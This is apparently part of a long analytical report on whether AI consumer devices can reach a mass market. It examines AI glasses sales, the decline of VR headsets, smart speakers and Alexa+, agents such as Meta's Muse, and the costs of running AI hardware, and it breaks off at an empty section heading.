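The year-earlier quarter was hard to beat. Wearables had added more than four percentage points to EssilorLuxottica's growth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Eyewear Intelligence's *EssilorLuxottica posts record growth in Q3*. That is roughly €250 million of extra revenue, so wearables must have brought in only about €150 million in the third quarter of 2024. Their sales had nearly tripled in a year, which any product would struggle to repeat.

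A high starting point lowers percentage growth, but it doesn't explain why the increase also shrank in euros. Sales of wearables grew by about €250 million in one year and €84 million in the next. If they had grown by €250 million again, growth would still have been about 60%. Something else must also have reduced the number of new buyers or the amount they spent.

Some of those buyers may have been waiting for Google's glasses, made with Samsung and the eyewear brands Gentle Monster and Warby Parker. Mehta's *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR* (2026) reports that pre-orders opened on 12 November, after months of leaks and official teasers. The glasses start at $395 and work with iPhones and some Android phones. They were still not on sale in early December. Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026) gives 10 December as the shipping date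 in the United States and South Korea.

There is no direct evidence that many people put off buying AI glasses to wait for Google's, though waiting would be sensible for the same reasons as with camcorders. Analysts at Bernstein thought the coming launch gave EssilorLuxottica good reason to be cautious about the fourth quarter. All 16 Gentle Monster models sold out in pre-order, but the companies haven't disclosed how many pairs were available. If people were waiting, total sales of AI glasses should jump once Google's are in the shops, but if Google's sales only replace Meta's, the buyers would have bought a pair anyway.

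China doesn't fit this explanation well. Google does not offer its Gemini assistant on the mainland, and China's smart eyewear shipments fell for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC data in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). But IDC's category appears to include headsets, so the decline may not have come from AI glasses.

Privacy concern had been growing all year, and by August schools and other venues were restricting the glasses. The European regulators' statement and Norway's plan for a ban came in October, after the quarter ended, so they can't have caused the slowdown. If privacy were the main cause, sales should have weakened most in the countries where public debate was most intense, and the camera-free model Meta announced in September should sell unusually well. Neither company has published sales by country or by model.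 EssilorLuxottica's shops and websites in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by more than 10% in the quarter, but that figure covers all types of eyewear.

If the slowdown were the start of a saddle, it would be a very early one, since the average saddle in consumer electronics began when 26% of households owned the product. Sales of AI glasses were also still rising, so no dip had begun.

Perhaps few people want AI glasses. Adding the 2 million pairs sold by early 2025, the 7 million sold in 2025 and Omdia's 3.4 million for Meta in the first half of 2026 gives about 12.4 million worldwide. North America accounted for 37% of smart glasses shipments in late 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139 Percent YoY in H2 2025* (2026). Even if half of the pairs had gone to the United States and every buyer had bought one pair and kept it, fewer than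 3% of American adults would own one.

In the Bass model, yearly adoptions usually peak when roughly half of the eventual buyers have bought. If American sales peaked when 3% of adults had bought the glasses, about 6% would eventually buy them, well short of the 10% that separates a niche from a larger market. That is possible, but one slow quarter isn't much evidence for it, and sales of successful products have typically taken off at around 3% ownership.

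Of these causes, the comparison with a stronger period a year earlier has the best evidence, though it leaves a sizeable part of the slowdown unexplained. Fourth-quarter results may not settle what caused the slowdown, because they will be compared with an even stronger quarter. EssilorLuxottica's total revenue grew by 18.4% in the last quarter of 2025, its fastest growth that year.

### Virtual reality headsets

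The last time Meta led a fast-growing new hardware category, the growth stopped. The company, then called Facebook, bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted a billion people in virtual reality.

Forecasters were nearly as hopeful. In 2016, IDC predicted that companies would ship 110 million virtual and augmented reality headsets in 2020. It later counted about 6 million. Also in 2016, Goldman Sachs expected the hardware to be worth $45 billion a year by 2025 in its central case. IDC's 2026 forecasts for mixed reality headsets and display glasses total about $4 billion.

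Headsets had one very good year in 2021, when shipments of all headsets reached about 11 million, more than the 8.7 million AI glasses Omdia counted in 2025. The $299 Quest 2 had arrived in late 2020, when many people were stuck at home. An observer in early 2022 could have made much the same case for headsets that people now make for glasses, citing falling prices, a dominant maker with plenty of money and sales that had nearly doubled in a year.

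Shipments then fell for four years in a row. They fell another 38.7% in the first half of 2026, to 1.9 million, according to Omdia figures in MacTech's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026). That total includes display glasses, whose shipments were growing, so headset shipments alone must have fallen by about half, from 2.8 million to 1.4 million. Meta's Quest shipments had already fallen 42.3% in 2025 (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026).

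Warning signs appeared in the usage data before they appeared in the sales data. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022, citing internal Meta documents, that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. In a 2023 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29% of American teenagers owned a headset, but only 4% of those owners used it every day. By the 10% standard, headsets were well beyond a niche among teenagers, even though most were little used.

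Meta's head of virtual reality, Mark Rabkin, told employees in early 2023 that the company had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets, but that people who had bought one the previous Christmas were less keen on it than the early buyers. Moore would have predicted this, since the later buyers were ordinary people using a product that enthusiasts had liked. It also fits the view that most households had no lasting need for a headset. Price explains it less convincingly, because these people already owned one.

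Apple's Vision Pro ran into the same problem sooner. It went on sale in February 2024 for $3,499. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimated that Apple took 160,000 to 180,000 orders in the first weekend, and IDC put shipments for the whole of 2024 at about 390,000. If both estimates are right, the first weekend's orders equaled more than 40% of the year's shipments. Enthusiasts bought almost at once, and few others followed. Apple released a version with a faster chip in 2025 at the same price. That October, Bloomberg reported that Apple had paused work on a cheaper, lighter model to concentrate on smart glasses.

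The Vision Pro's price makes it weak evidence about what ordinary buyers want. The Quest is a better comparison because it cost about as much as AI glasses do. Companies shipped about 11 million headsets in a single year, with the Quest leading the category, but a mass market did not follow.

A headset, however, shuts out the room, so the owner has to set aside time for it. People can wear AI glasses during other activities, and the glasses still work as sunglasses or reading glasses when the battery is flat. Owners are therefore less likely to abandon them than a headset, although they may stop using the AI.

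### Is a lasting niche a failure?

Virtual reality has so far failed by Zuckerberg's standard of a billion users, but it has done reasonably well for games and training. Quest owners had spent more than $1.5 billion on apps by late 2022, and some employers use headsets to train staff for tasks that would be dangerous or expensive to rehearse in real life. People who play every week can find a headset worthwhile even if few others own one.

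Device owners suffer when a company has planned for a much larger market than it gets. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the staff in the division that makes its headsets and glasses, and closed three studios that made virtual reality games. A smaller company that expected only a few million customers might have kept the studios open.

AI glasses could also be a good business without becoming common. If 5% of American adults owned a pair and replaced it every three years, they would buy about 4.5 million pairs a year. At $300 each, that is over $1.3 billion in annual sales in one country. Such a market could satisfy EssilorLuxottica, since it also sells the lenses, but probably not Meta, which hopes the glasses will one day replace some of what people do on phones.

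### How reliable are the forecasts?

Research firms still expect AI glasses to become much more than a niche product. In September 2025, Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026* forecast a market of 10 million units for 2026, but warned that privacy concerns and resistance to wearing the glasses all day could slow adoption beyond early enthusiasts. Omdia raised its forecast to more than 15 million after a strong end to 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026).

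With 4.2 million shipped by June, reaching the higher, revised forecast would require almost 11 million more in the second half. If second-half shipments grew by 20% from Omdia's implied figure for late 2025, in line with EssilorLuxottica's third-quarter revenue growth, the year's total would be about 12.4 million, above the original forecast but below the revised one. Google's launch could add to that total, though only three weeks of the year remain after 10 December.

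Forecasters do much better over short periods. In December 2025, *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) predicted that shipments of headsets and glasses would grow by 41.6% that year, and IDC later put the growth at 44.4%. Llamas and Ubrani already had most of the year's data when they made their forecast. The 2016 forecasts, made four years or more ahead for a product few people had tried, were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

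IDC's current long-range forecasts need to be read with that in mind. It expects shipments of display-less glasses to double from 13.6 million in 2026 to 27.3 million in 2030, while their average price falls from $376 to $229. It also expects mixed reality headsets to recover from 3.2 million to 10.4 million over the same period, although its own *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* (2026) describes falling interest in headsets. The glasses forecast is more plausible because it requires growth of only about 19% a year. But even with 27 million pairs sold worldwide each year, some of them replacements, ownership in most countries might remain well below 10% of adults.

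### The figures that would settle it

Penetration, the share of adults who own AI glasses, is the easiest measure to obtain. An annual survey of randomly chosen adults in one country would show whether ownership is still rising or existing owners are buying second pairs. Launches in other countries would not affect the result. If penetration in the United States passed 10%, that would rule out the idea that the market is already nearing saturation.

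Monthly use is harder for outsiders to judge, because only the makers can measure it accurately. Meta said in April 2025 that Ray-Ban Meta had more than four times as many monthly users as a year earlier, but it gave no total. Sales had also risen steeply, so the claim doesn't show what share of buyers kept using the glasses. The most useful number would be the share of buyers from a year ago who used their glasses in the past month. For Ray-Ban Stories, monthly users came to less than a tenth of all pairs sold.

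The makers would have to define use carefully. Someone with prescription lenses may wear the glasses every day to see, without ever talking to the assistant or taking a photograph. EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026) points out that shipment totals don't show how often people use features such as live captions or translation either. Separate counts for music, calls, photographs and the assistant would show whether people want AI glasses or mainly want open-ear headphones.

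Data on repeat purchases should soon be available. The batteries in the glasses lose capacity over a few years, and owners can't easily replace them. People who bought the first Ray-Ban Meta in late 2023 are therefore starting to choose between another AI pair and ordinary frames. If most of them buy another AI pair, that will be strong evidence that the glasses meet a lasting need. If they go back to ordinary frames, sales could fall quickly once few first-time buyers are left.

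Sales to people who don't already wear glasses would show how far the market can grow. Roughly six in ten American adults wear prescription glasses, and for them an AI pair is nothing extra to carry. The others would have to start wearing glasses just for the electronics, except in bright sun, when they might wear sunglasses anyway. If only people with prescriptions bought AI glasses, more than 80% of them would have to do so before half of all adults owned a pair.

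## Does better AI make a separate device worth owning?

Many buyers of AI glasses needed glasses anyway, so their purchases don't show whether a good assistant is reason enough to buy a new device. The heads of OpenAI and Meta expect it will be. Sceptics reply that AI reached a mass audience through phones and computers, and that most people have no reason to use it anywhere else.

### The argument for new hardware

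Sam Altman and Jony Ive presented their case for a new device in May 2025, when OpenAI announced that it was buying Ive's hardware company, io. In a video about the deal, Altman complained about the steps it took to ask ChatGPT a question on a laptop, from getting the machine out to typing in a browser. Ive said the products people used to reach AI were "decades old" and that there was surely something beyond them. Later that year, Altman compared using current devices to walking through Times Square and said he wanted OpenAI's device to feel like sitting in a cabin by a lake.

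Mark Zuckerberg puts more weight on what a device can see and hear. In a July 2025 essay, he predicted that glasses would become "our primary computing devices" because they share the wearer's view and can help throughout the day. He told investors that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "cognitive disadvantage". In September 2026, he said he had once expected virtual reality to reach the mass market before AI, but that Meta was now building "the best devices for personal superintelligence" (*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, 2026).

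Altman and Ive mainly claim that a new device would make an assistant easier to reach. Zuckerberg claims that it would give the assistant information that a phone in a pocket can't collect. OpenAI and Meta also have a commercial motive, since they reach most of their users through phones whose software Apple and Google control.

Hanneke Faber, the chief executive of the accessories maker Logitech, told Bloomberg in 2025 that the AI gadgets on sale were "a solution looking for a problem that doesn't exist". After Meta showed its 2026 devices, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Meta’s Muse & Glasses*, called most of them "Science Projects" for early adopters. He thought Muse, Meta's new AI app, was more important.

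### How chatbots spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. By August 2025, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They estimated that adoption had reached about 20% for personal computers three years after the first IBM PC, and about 30% for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison favours AI, because a computer cost thousands of dollars, while most people in 2022 already owned everything they needed to use a chatbot. Sceptics doubt the need for a separate AI device for the same reason, since people can use better AI on the devices they already have.

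People also use AI regularly, though fewer do so than have tried it. In Reuters Institute surveys of six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, the share of people who had ever used a generative AI tool rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while the share who had used one in the past week rose from 18% to 34%. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. Apptopia, which estimates mobile app use, found that growth in American AI apps was slowing in August 2026, but that time per user, excluding Grok, rose by 6.8% in a month. People also pay for AI apps, and *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* reports that spending on AI helped to lift revenue from non-game apps above revenue from games for the first time in 2025.

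Free software has an advantage over hardware even when both are equally useful, because people often can't judge an assistant until they have used it for a while. Suppose a device has a one-in-five chance of being worth $1,000 to its buyer and is otherwise worth nothing. On average it is worth $200, so a careful person won't pay $300 for it, although one buyer in five would have come out $700 ahead. If the same assistant is a free app, everyone can try it, and the one in five who find it useful will keep using it.

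A device maker can reduce this problem by accepting returns. If sending the device back costs the buyer $30 in time and trouble, trying it is worth 0.2 × $700 − 0.8 × $30, or $116, and the careful person should order one. This policy works only if the maker can afford to take back four devices out of five.

A free app is also easy to drop. Apptopia estimates that Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July 2026, falling from 1.1 million to 181,000. Early user numbers can therefore be as misleading for apps as for gadgets.

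The spread of chatbots proves that AI can reach a mass public without new hardware, but new hardware could still add something. In 1999 tens of millions of people were happily using the web on desktop computers, and a survey would probably have found little demand among them for a pocket-sized browser. A better test of whether improved AI makes a device more useful is a device that people already owned when its assistant suddenly improved.

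### What people did with smart speakers

Smart speakers nearly provide that test. They spread quickly in the late 2010s and then levelled off. In Edison Research's annual surveys, about 35% of Americans aged 12 and over owned one in each year from 2022 to 2025, which is well beyond a niche.

Owners used smart speakers mostly for a few simple things. For *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues collected about 259,000 commands from the histories of 82 Alexa devices and 88 Google Home devices. The most common commands were to play music, look things up and control other devices, such as lights. Frank Bentley and colleagues had earlier studied the same Google Home devices over an average of 110 days and found that owners rarely explored new topics.

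Amazon had hoped people would use Alexa for more, especially shopping. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with an Alexa device had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those who tried it did not do it again. According to internal documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2021, new owners took no more than three hours to discover half of the features they would ever use, and in some years 15% to 25% of new users had stopped using Alexa by their second week.

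The pattern was similar in Japan just before Alexa+ launched there. At a launch event in October 2026, Amazon's Mai Maruyama said that Japanese customers had spoken to Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). In the past year they had also played 520 million hours of music and used Alexa for 2.6 billion actions in the home, such as turning on an air conditioner. Maruyama gave the number of customers only as "millions". If there were 5 million, each spoke to Alexa five or six times and played about 17 minutes of music a day, on average.

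This is regular use, and it meets a lasting need. Someone with flour on their hands can set a timer without touching anything. But none of it required much intelligence. People may have asked for so little because the old assistants failed at anything complicated, so they learned not to try. Or a kitchen speaker may suit music and timers but not most other things. If the first explanation is right, a better assistant should change what people do with the same speaker.

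### A stronger model in the same speaker

The old Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands. Alexa+ uses large language models to interpret requests and choose which services to use, so people can speak more naturally and ask for several things at once. Amazon first offered it to people who requested early access, with priority for owners of speakers with screens, and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Prime members get it free on Echo devices, tablets, the phone app and the web, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). Japan's early-access version is free for now, but people without Prime will later pay 3,000 yen a month, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

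In early 2026 Amazon said that people had two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the old Alexa, shopped three times as much and used it for recipes five times as often. Conversations also nearly doubled on Amazon's Fire TV devices, according to Rijo (2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). The assistant has also gained new tasks. In October 2026 the travel company eDreams ODIGEO let people book a holiday by talking to an Echo (Wilmot, 2026, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*).

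These numbers support the first explanation, but Amazon did not run an experiment, and the biggest problem is that the people who got Alexa+ first may already have used Alexa more than most owners. Suppose a fifth of owners talk to Alexa ten times a day and the rest do so 2.5 times, for an average of four. If only the heavy users ask for early access, Alexa+ users will average ten conversations a day, 2.5 times the old average for all owners, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. Comparing the same people before and after they got Alexa+ would solve this, but Amazon hasn't described its method in enough detail to tell whether it did so.

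The Fire TV figure is less open to this objection because Amazon has put Alexa+ on every Fire TV device in the United States at no charge. But a television has a screen, which makes it easier to choose from a list of films than on a speaker.

Other changes at the same time may explain some of the extra conversations. Amazon released new Echo speakers, and owners were curious about the new assistant. Hundreds of millions of people were also learning from chatbots how to make more than simple requests. Amazon's *Alexa+ at your fingertips* invites people to plan parties and draft messages in a web browser, so some of the extra conversations may have taken place on a laptop. Those would support the sceptics, because they didn't require a separate device.

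How much the increase matters also depends on where it started. If 2% of owners shopped by voice in a year and that share tripled, 94% still wouldn't. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in a year. That total doesn't show how many of them used it by talking to a smart speaker.

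Some owners complained that Alexa+ was slow, talked too much and sometimes failed at things the old version had done reliably. Some Prime members also objected that Amazon had upgraded them without asking, though they could switch back with a spoken command.

Google had similar trouble with Gemini for Home, which began replacing its older assistant on smart speakers in the United States in October 2025. Owners reported delays and failures with ordinary requests. Gemini could also describe home security camera footage, but it misidentified a dog in an Ars Technica reviewer's family room as a deer. Longer spoken conversations on a speaker required a subscription, so fewer people tried the feature that had improved most.

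A stronger model can do worse at simple tasks because it interprets each request afresh, whereas the old system followed a fixed rule. This matters a lot on a device that people use mainly for simple tasks. If a household gives 50 basic commands a week and the success rate drops from 99% to 96%, failures rise from one every two weeks to four. The household may well notice that more than a better answer to an occasional hard question.

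So better AI has probably made people use their speakers more, though by less than Amazon's multiples suggest. These figures don't show whether it has given anyone a reason to buy one, because they all describe people who already owned a device. If it has, the share of Americans with a smart speaker should start rising again after several flat years. Japan may be a cleaner comparison because Amazon has published totals from before the change, although it launched a new Echo Dot and a bedside clock there together with Alexa+.

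### Assistants that act for their users

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, might give people a stronger reason to want new hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals without waiting for instructions. Muse was released in September, and people can connect it to their email and bank accounts and have it fill in forms, book tables and pay bills.

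Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, needs no new device. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), people talk to Muse in something like a text-message thread, and the work happens on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's data centres.

Muse grew very fast, but the counts measure different things.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accounts set up in the US and Canada by 21 October | More than 10 million |
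| App downloads in the first 40 days | 10.9 million |
| People who use it in some way each week | More than 4 million |
| People who give it at least one instruction each week | More than 3 million |
| People who used it on 16 October | 2.5 million |

The number of accounts comes from CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, makes the stronger claim that the same 10 million are people who "used" it. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives the weekly figures, from internal data its reporters saw some weeks after launch. Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) gives estimates of downloads and daily use by the research firm Sensor Tower.

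Sensor Tower also estimated that 30% of Americans who installed Muse were still using it after 7 days and 23% after 14. Those rates were higher than the averages for rival AI apps, 19% and 16%, but more than three-quarters of the people who installed Muse had still stopped using it within two weeks.

The daily total therefore depended on a steady supply of new users. If downloads were spread evenly over the 40 days, about 7 million people had installed the app more than two weeks earlier, and 23% of them is 1.6 million. At least 900,000 of the 2.5 million daily users, over a third, would then have installed it within the past two weeks. The actual share was probably higher, because Muse had only a little over 500,000 users in its first week and must have gained most of its downloads later. To attract new users, Meta spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October.

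OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a person connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December, Fortune reported. Paying users are usually a better sign of demand than free accounts, but most of these people were already paying for ChatGPT and got Dots at no extra cost. Only three days have passed since the wider release, so it is too early to know how many will keep using them.

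Both agents began as software, which supports the sceptics' case. Muse gained more than 10 million accounts in six weeks, while Meta took almost three years to sell roughly 12 million pairs of AI glasses. However, opening a free account is a much smaller commitment than spending $300, and many of the glasses may still be in daily use.

Better agents may even weaken Altman's argument about convenience. Suppose it takes ten seconds to get out a phone and open an app. Someone who asks an assistant 20 short questions a day spends over three minutes a day doing this, so a device that removed the delay would be worth something. If a capable agent needs only two instructions a day and then works alone for an hour, the same device would save 20 seconds a day.

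Agents strengthen Zuckerberg's argument, though. An agent that is supposed to help without being asked has to detect what is happening, which it can't do from a phone in a pocket. Zuckerberg has said he expects Muse to serve "billions of people" (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*), and Meta is already designing hardware for it. The Muse Charm, a small screen like a smartwatch without a strap, shows the owner's agent as an animated character. Meta planned to ship it by the end of 2026 but did not announce a price in September. From that description, it is hard to see what the Charm adds to a phone, which can show the same character on a bigger screen.

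New hardware also doesn't give an agent access to other companies' services. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop and would block a Charm too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient".

### OpenAI's planned speaker

OpenAI has confirmed very little about its first device. In 2025, it announced that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion. In court papers that year, an io executive said the first product would be neither an in-ear device nor a wearable. In January 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was on track to unveil a device in the second half of the year, but did not promise that it would go on sale by then (新浪网's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品*, 2026). The following month, OpenAI told a court that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027.

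The other details about OpenAI's first device come from unnamed sources. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the product would be a speaker with a camera that learns about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI was reportedly also working on a smart lamp and considering glasses. Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the speaker would have a battery and parts that move by themselves, but no screen. Horne's *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026) adds that people could carry it around the house and that OpenAI planned to release it in 2027, though the timing could change. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report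 that described a doughnut shape and a price above $300.

If those reports are right, the device is much less radical than Ive's talk of replacing decades-old products suggested. *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* (Wallace, 2026) describes it as a rival to Amazon's speakers, not to the iPhone. A speaker is a more realistic product than the Humane AI Pin, since millions of homes already have a place for one. But Amazon was selling the Echo Dot for $50 a decade ago, and OpenAI's speaker would cost at least six times as much. Customers could also keep using ChatGPT on their phones. To be worth the price, the speaker would have to do things that neither a cheap Echo nor a phone can do.

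### What a phone can't do

Some tasks make a separate device worth owning, but many of them depend on where the device is or what sensors it has, and an ordinary assistant could manage them.

| Task | What a separate device adds | Does it need strong AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing music for a whole room | A bigger loudspeaker | No |
| Setting a timer from across the kitchen | Microphones that pick up a distant voice | No |
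| Measuring heart rate during sleep | A sensor against the skin | No |
| Helping a child or an older person who has no phone | A voice anyone in the room can talk to | For some requests |
| Describing the street to a blind person who is walking | A camera at eye level and free hands | Yes |
| Reminding someone about a pan left on the stove | A camera that watches the room | Yes |

A phone can do some of what these devices do. It can respond to a voice while lying on a table, and a blind person can point it at a sign. A separate device is better because it is always in position, but how much that matters depends on the person. A spoken description of the street, for example, is almost useless to someone who can see.

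Amazon makes the strongest case for a shared device. At the Japanese launch, its regional manager Gianmaria Visconti said that most AI products are made for individuals, who have to take out a phone, tap the screen and open an app. A child can ask a speaker for help with homework, and an older person can have it check whether they have taken their medicine. Visconti was promoting Amazon's speakers, but his point is good, because these people can't simply use their own phones. It also fits what Rabbit's founder said about older buyers of the R1. It is unclear how many households need this, since many older people have smartphones and a parent can lend a child one.

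Better AI could make a new device worth owning for the tasks in the last two rows. Older assistants could not do them, and a phone does them awkwardly or not at all. But both tasks require a camera that stays on around other people, who may object to it as they do to camera glasses. Without the camera, the device would lose most of what sets it apart from a phone.

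## Can a company afford to sell AI devices to ordinary households?

Most AI devices send speech or images to large models in a data centre, and the seller pays for the computing. A camera that watches a stove therefore costs its seller money for as long as it is on, unless it can interpret the pictures itself. A company that sold a camcorder in 2000 had almost no further costs unless the camcorder broke. The seller of an AI device can lose money on it for years after the sale, and loses the most on the owners who use it most.

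### The cost of a device after the sale

Suppose a company sells a device for $300 and keeps a margin of $60 after making and distributing it. If the average owner uses $3 of computing a month, the margin is gone after 20 months. An owner who uses the device for five years costs the company $180 in computing, for a loss of $120, while one who stops using it after three months costs $9 and leaves the company with $51.

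The company could add a subscription for the best features. If a quarter of owners pay for it throughout, the monthly fee at which the company breaks even is:

fee = (3 × months of use − 60) / (0.25 × months of use)

| Average time in use | Computing per device | Still to recover after the $60 margin | Fee that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | $60 | $0 | None |
| 3 years | $108 | $48 | $5.33 a month |
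| 5 years | $180 | $120 | $8 a month |

The longer people use the device, the closer the fee gets to $12, the amount each subscriber must pay if the fee has to cover all the computing. Subscribers would probably use the device more than other owners. If they used $9 of computing a month and everyone else used $2, the $12 fee would rise to $15.

Computing does get cheaper. If the cost of the same use fell by 30% a year, the margin would last almost 24 months, and the total cost of computing would never pass $120 per device. But owners may start using the device in ways that need more computing. An agent that works for an hour on one instruction can need far more than an assistant that answers a question. To reduce its computing costs, the company could run a smaller model on the device or on the owner's phone, but smaller models usually give worse answers.

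Running costs also make it harder to win buyers by cutting the price, which is how many earlier products won them. Cutting the price from $300 to $240 would eliminate the margin, and the company would lose money from the first month.

### Four ways to pay

| Way to pay | Example | Buyers it suits | Main risk for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price at purchase | Rabbit R1 | People who dislike monthly fees and expect to use the device a lot | Heavy users cost more than they paid |
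| Cheap device, with profit from later purchases or advertising | Early Amazon Echo speakers | Curious people and those buying presents | Owners may not buy anything else |
| Subscription | Plaud recorders | People with a regular need, especially at work | Occasional users won't pay |
| Bundling with an existing service | Alexa+ with Amazon Prime | Households that already pay for the service | The extra cost may bring in few new members |

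Charging the full price up front works best for the seller if many owners lose interest. By Rabbit's figures, its margin on a $199 R1 was about $90 to $100, which would pay for about 30 months of computing at $3 a month. Only about a fifth of owners were using the R1 each day in late 2024, so the average owner probably cost Rabbit much less than a daily user. Low use was a bad sign for the R1's future, but it helped limit Rabbit's running costs.

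Game console makers have often sold the hardware cheaply and profited from games. Microsoft's games division lost billions of dollars after the first Xbox went on sale in 2001, but later became profitable. A console owner has to buy games or a subscription to get much use out of it, whereas the owner of a smart speaker can set timers for years without buying anything more.

If a shop earns 5% on what it sells, a device owner who uses $3 of computing a month has to spend an extra $60 a month there to cover it. Ordering the usual washing powder by voice instead of by phone doesn't count towards the $60, because it brings the shop no new profit.

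A company needs less from each owner if it bundles the assistant with a membership, though few start-ups have one. For example, if a membership brings in $15 of profit a month and the assistant costs $3 a month per user, the company breaks even when one in five users would otherwise have cancelled or never joined.

An ordinary household that isn't sure it needs a device would like a low price and no monthly fee. A seller finds it hardest to make money on those terms, unless the device benefits another of its businesses.

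### Amazon's losses on Alexa

Amazon lost a great deal of money on its devices, even though it had another business that could profit from them. McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) reports that Amazon priced the Echo at cost, hoping that owners would use Alexa to buy more from its shop. Newser, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Echos, video doorbells and Fire TV sticks tended to cost more to make and sell than their list prices.

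Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted on Slashdot. The Journal could not determine the losses before or after those years. The total also covers Kindles, Fire TV and doorbells, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of it came from Alexa. The Journal described Kindle and the doorbell maker Ring as profitable, according to *Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI*, a commentary on the investigation. If they were already profitable in those years, the other devices lost even more than the total.

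Alexa owners made many requests, but few earned Amazon money. Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* reports that Alexa handled roughly a billion interactions a week in 2018, most of them simple requests. A former senior employee told the Wall Street Journal, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." The article puts that year's loss on Alexa at almost $5 billion, or nearly ten cents per interaction. Much of that must have gone on staff and cheap hardware rather than computing.

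Voice is also a poor way to shop for anything unfamiliar. A shopper can compare a dozen kettles on a screen in a few seconds, but would have to listen to a smart speaker describe them one at a time. Reordering the same batteries by voice is easy, but the household would probably have bought them anyway.

The commentary on the Journal's investigation disputes that extra shopping was the main aim. It argues that Amazon was betting on voice as a new computing platform, which might have freed it from depending on other companies' phones. According to Alfaro in *The Amazon Echo Is Dying of Success*, Amazon pointed to the hundreds of millions of devices it had sold as "the best measure of success". Those sales show that a subsidy can put a device in ordinary homes, but not that the seller can recover its money.

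Fortune (2022) reported that Amazon began cutting roughly 10,000 jobs in 2022, with the devices division hit hardest. Even so, Amazon could easily afford the division's losses. Amazon (2026) reported an operating profit of $28.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than its devices business was known to have lost in five years.

Amazon's pricing of Alexa+ suggests that the company no longer relies on voice shopping alone. When Amazon announced the service in February 2025, it set the American price at $19.99 a month, with no extra charge for Prime members, who then paid $14.99 a month. Anyone willing to pay for Alexa+ was better off joining Prime, so the fee serves mainly as a reason to join. The gap is wider in Japan, where ケータイ Watch reported a planned Alexa+ fee of 3,000 yen a month, five times what Prime cost after its 2023 price rise to 600 yen.

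Amazon also gives Alexa+ away where it has another way to earn money. It launched a free version for Fire TV in August 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free*. TechRadar's *Alexa+ is now free to use on Fire TV devices* reports that this version also covers some Hisense and Panasonic televisions and does not require Prime. Fire TV shows advertisements, so Amazon can earn money from viewers who never buy anything by voice.

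Amazon has also moved towards more expensive hardware. Its new tablets with Alexa+ start at $229 (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*), whereas its cheapest Fire tablets had long sold for under $100. A higher price leaves more money for running costs but deters some of the curious buyers who made the Echo Dot so popular.

### Heavy use and little revenue

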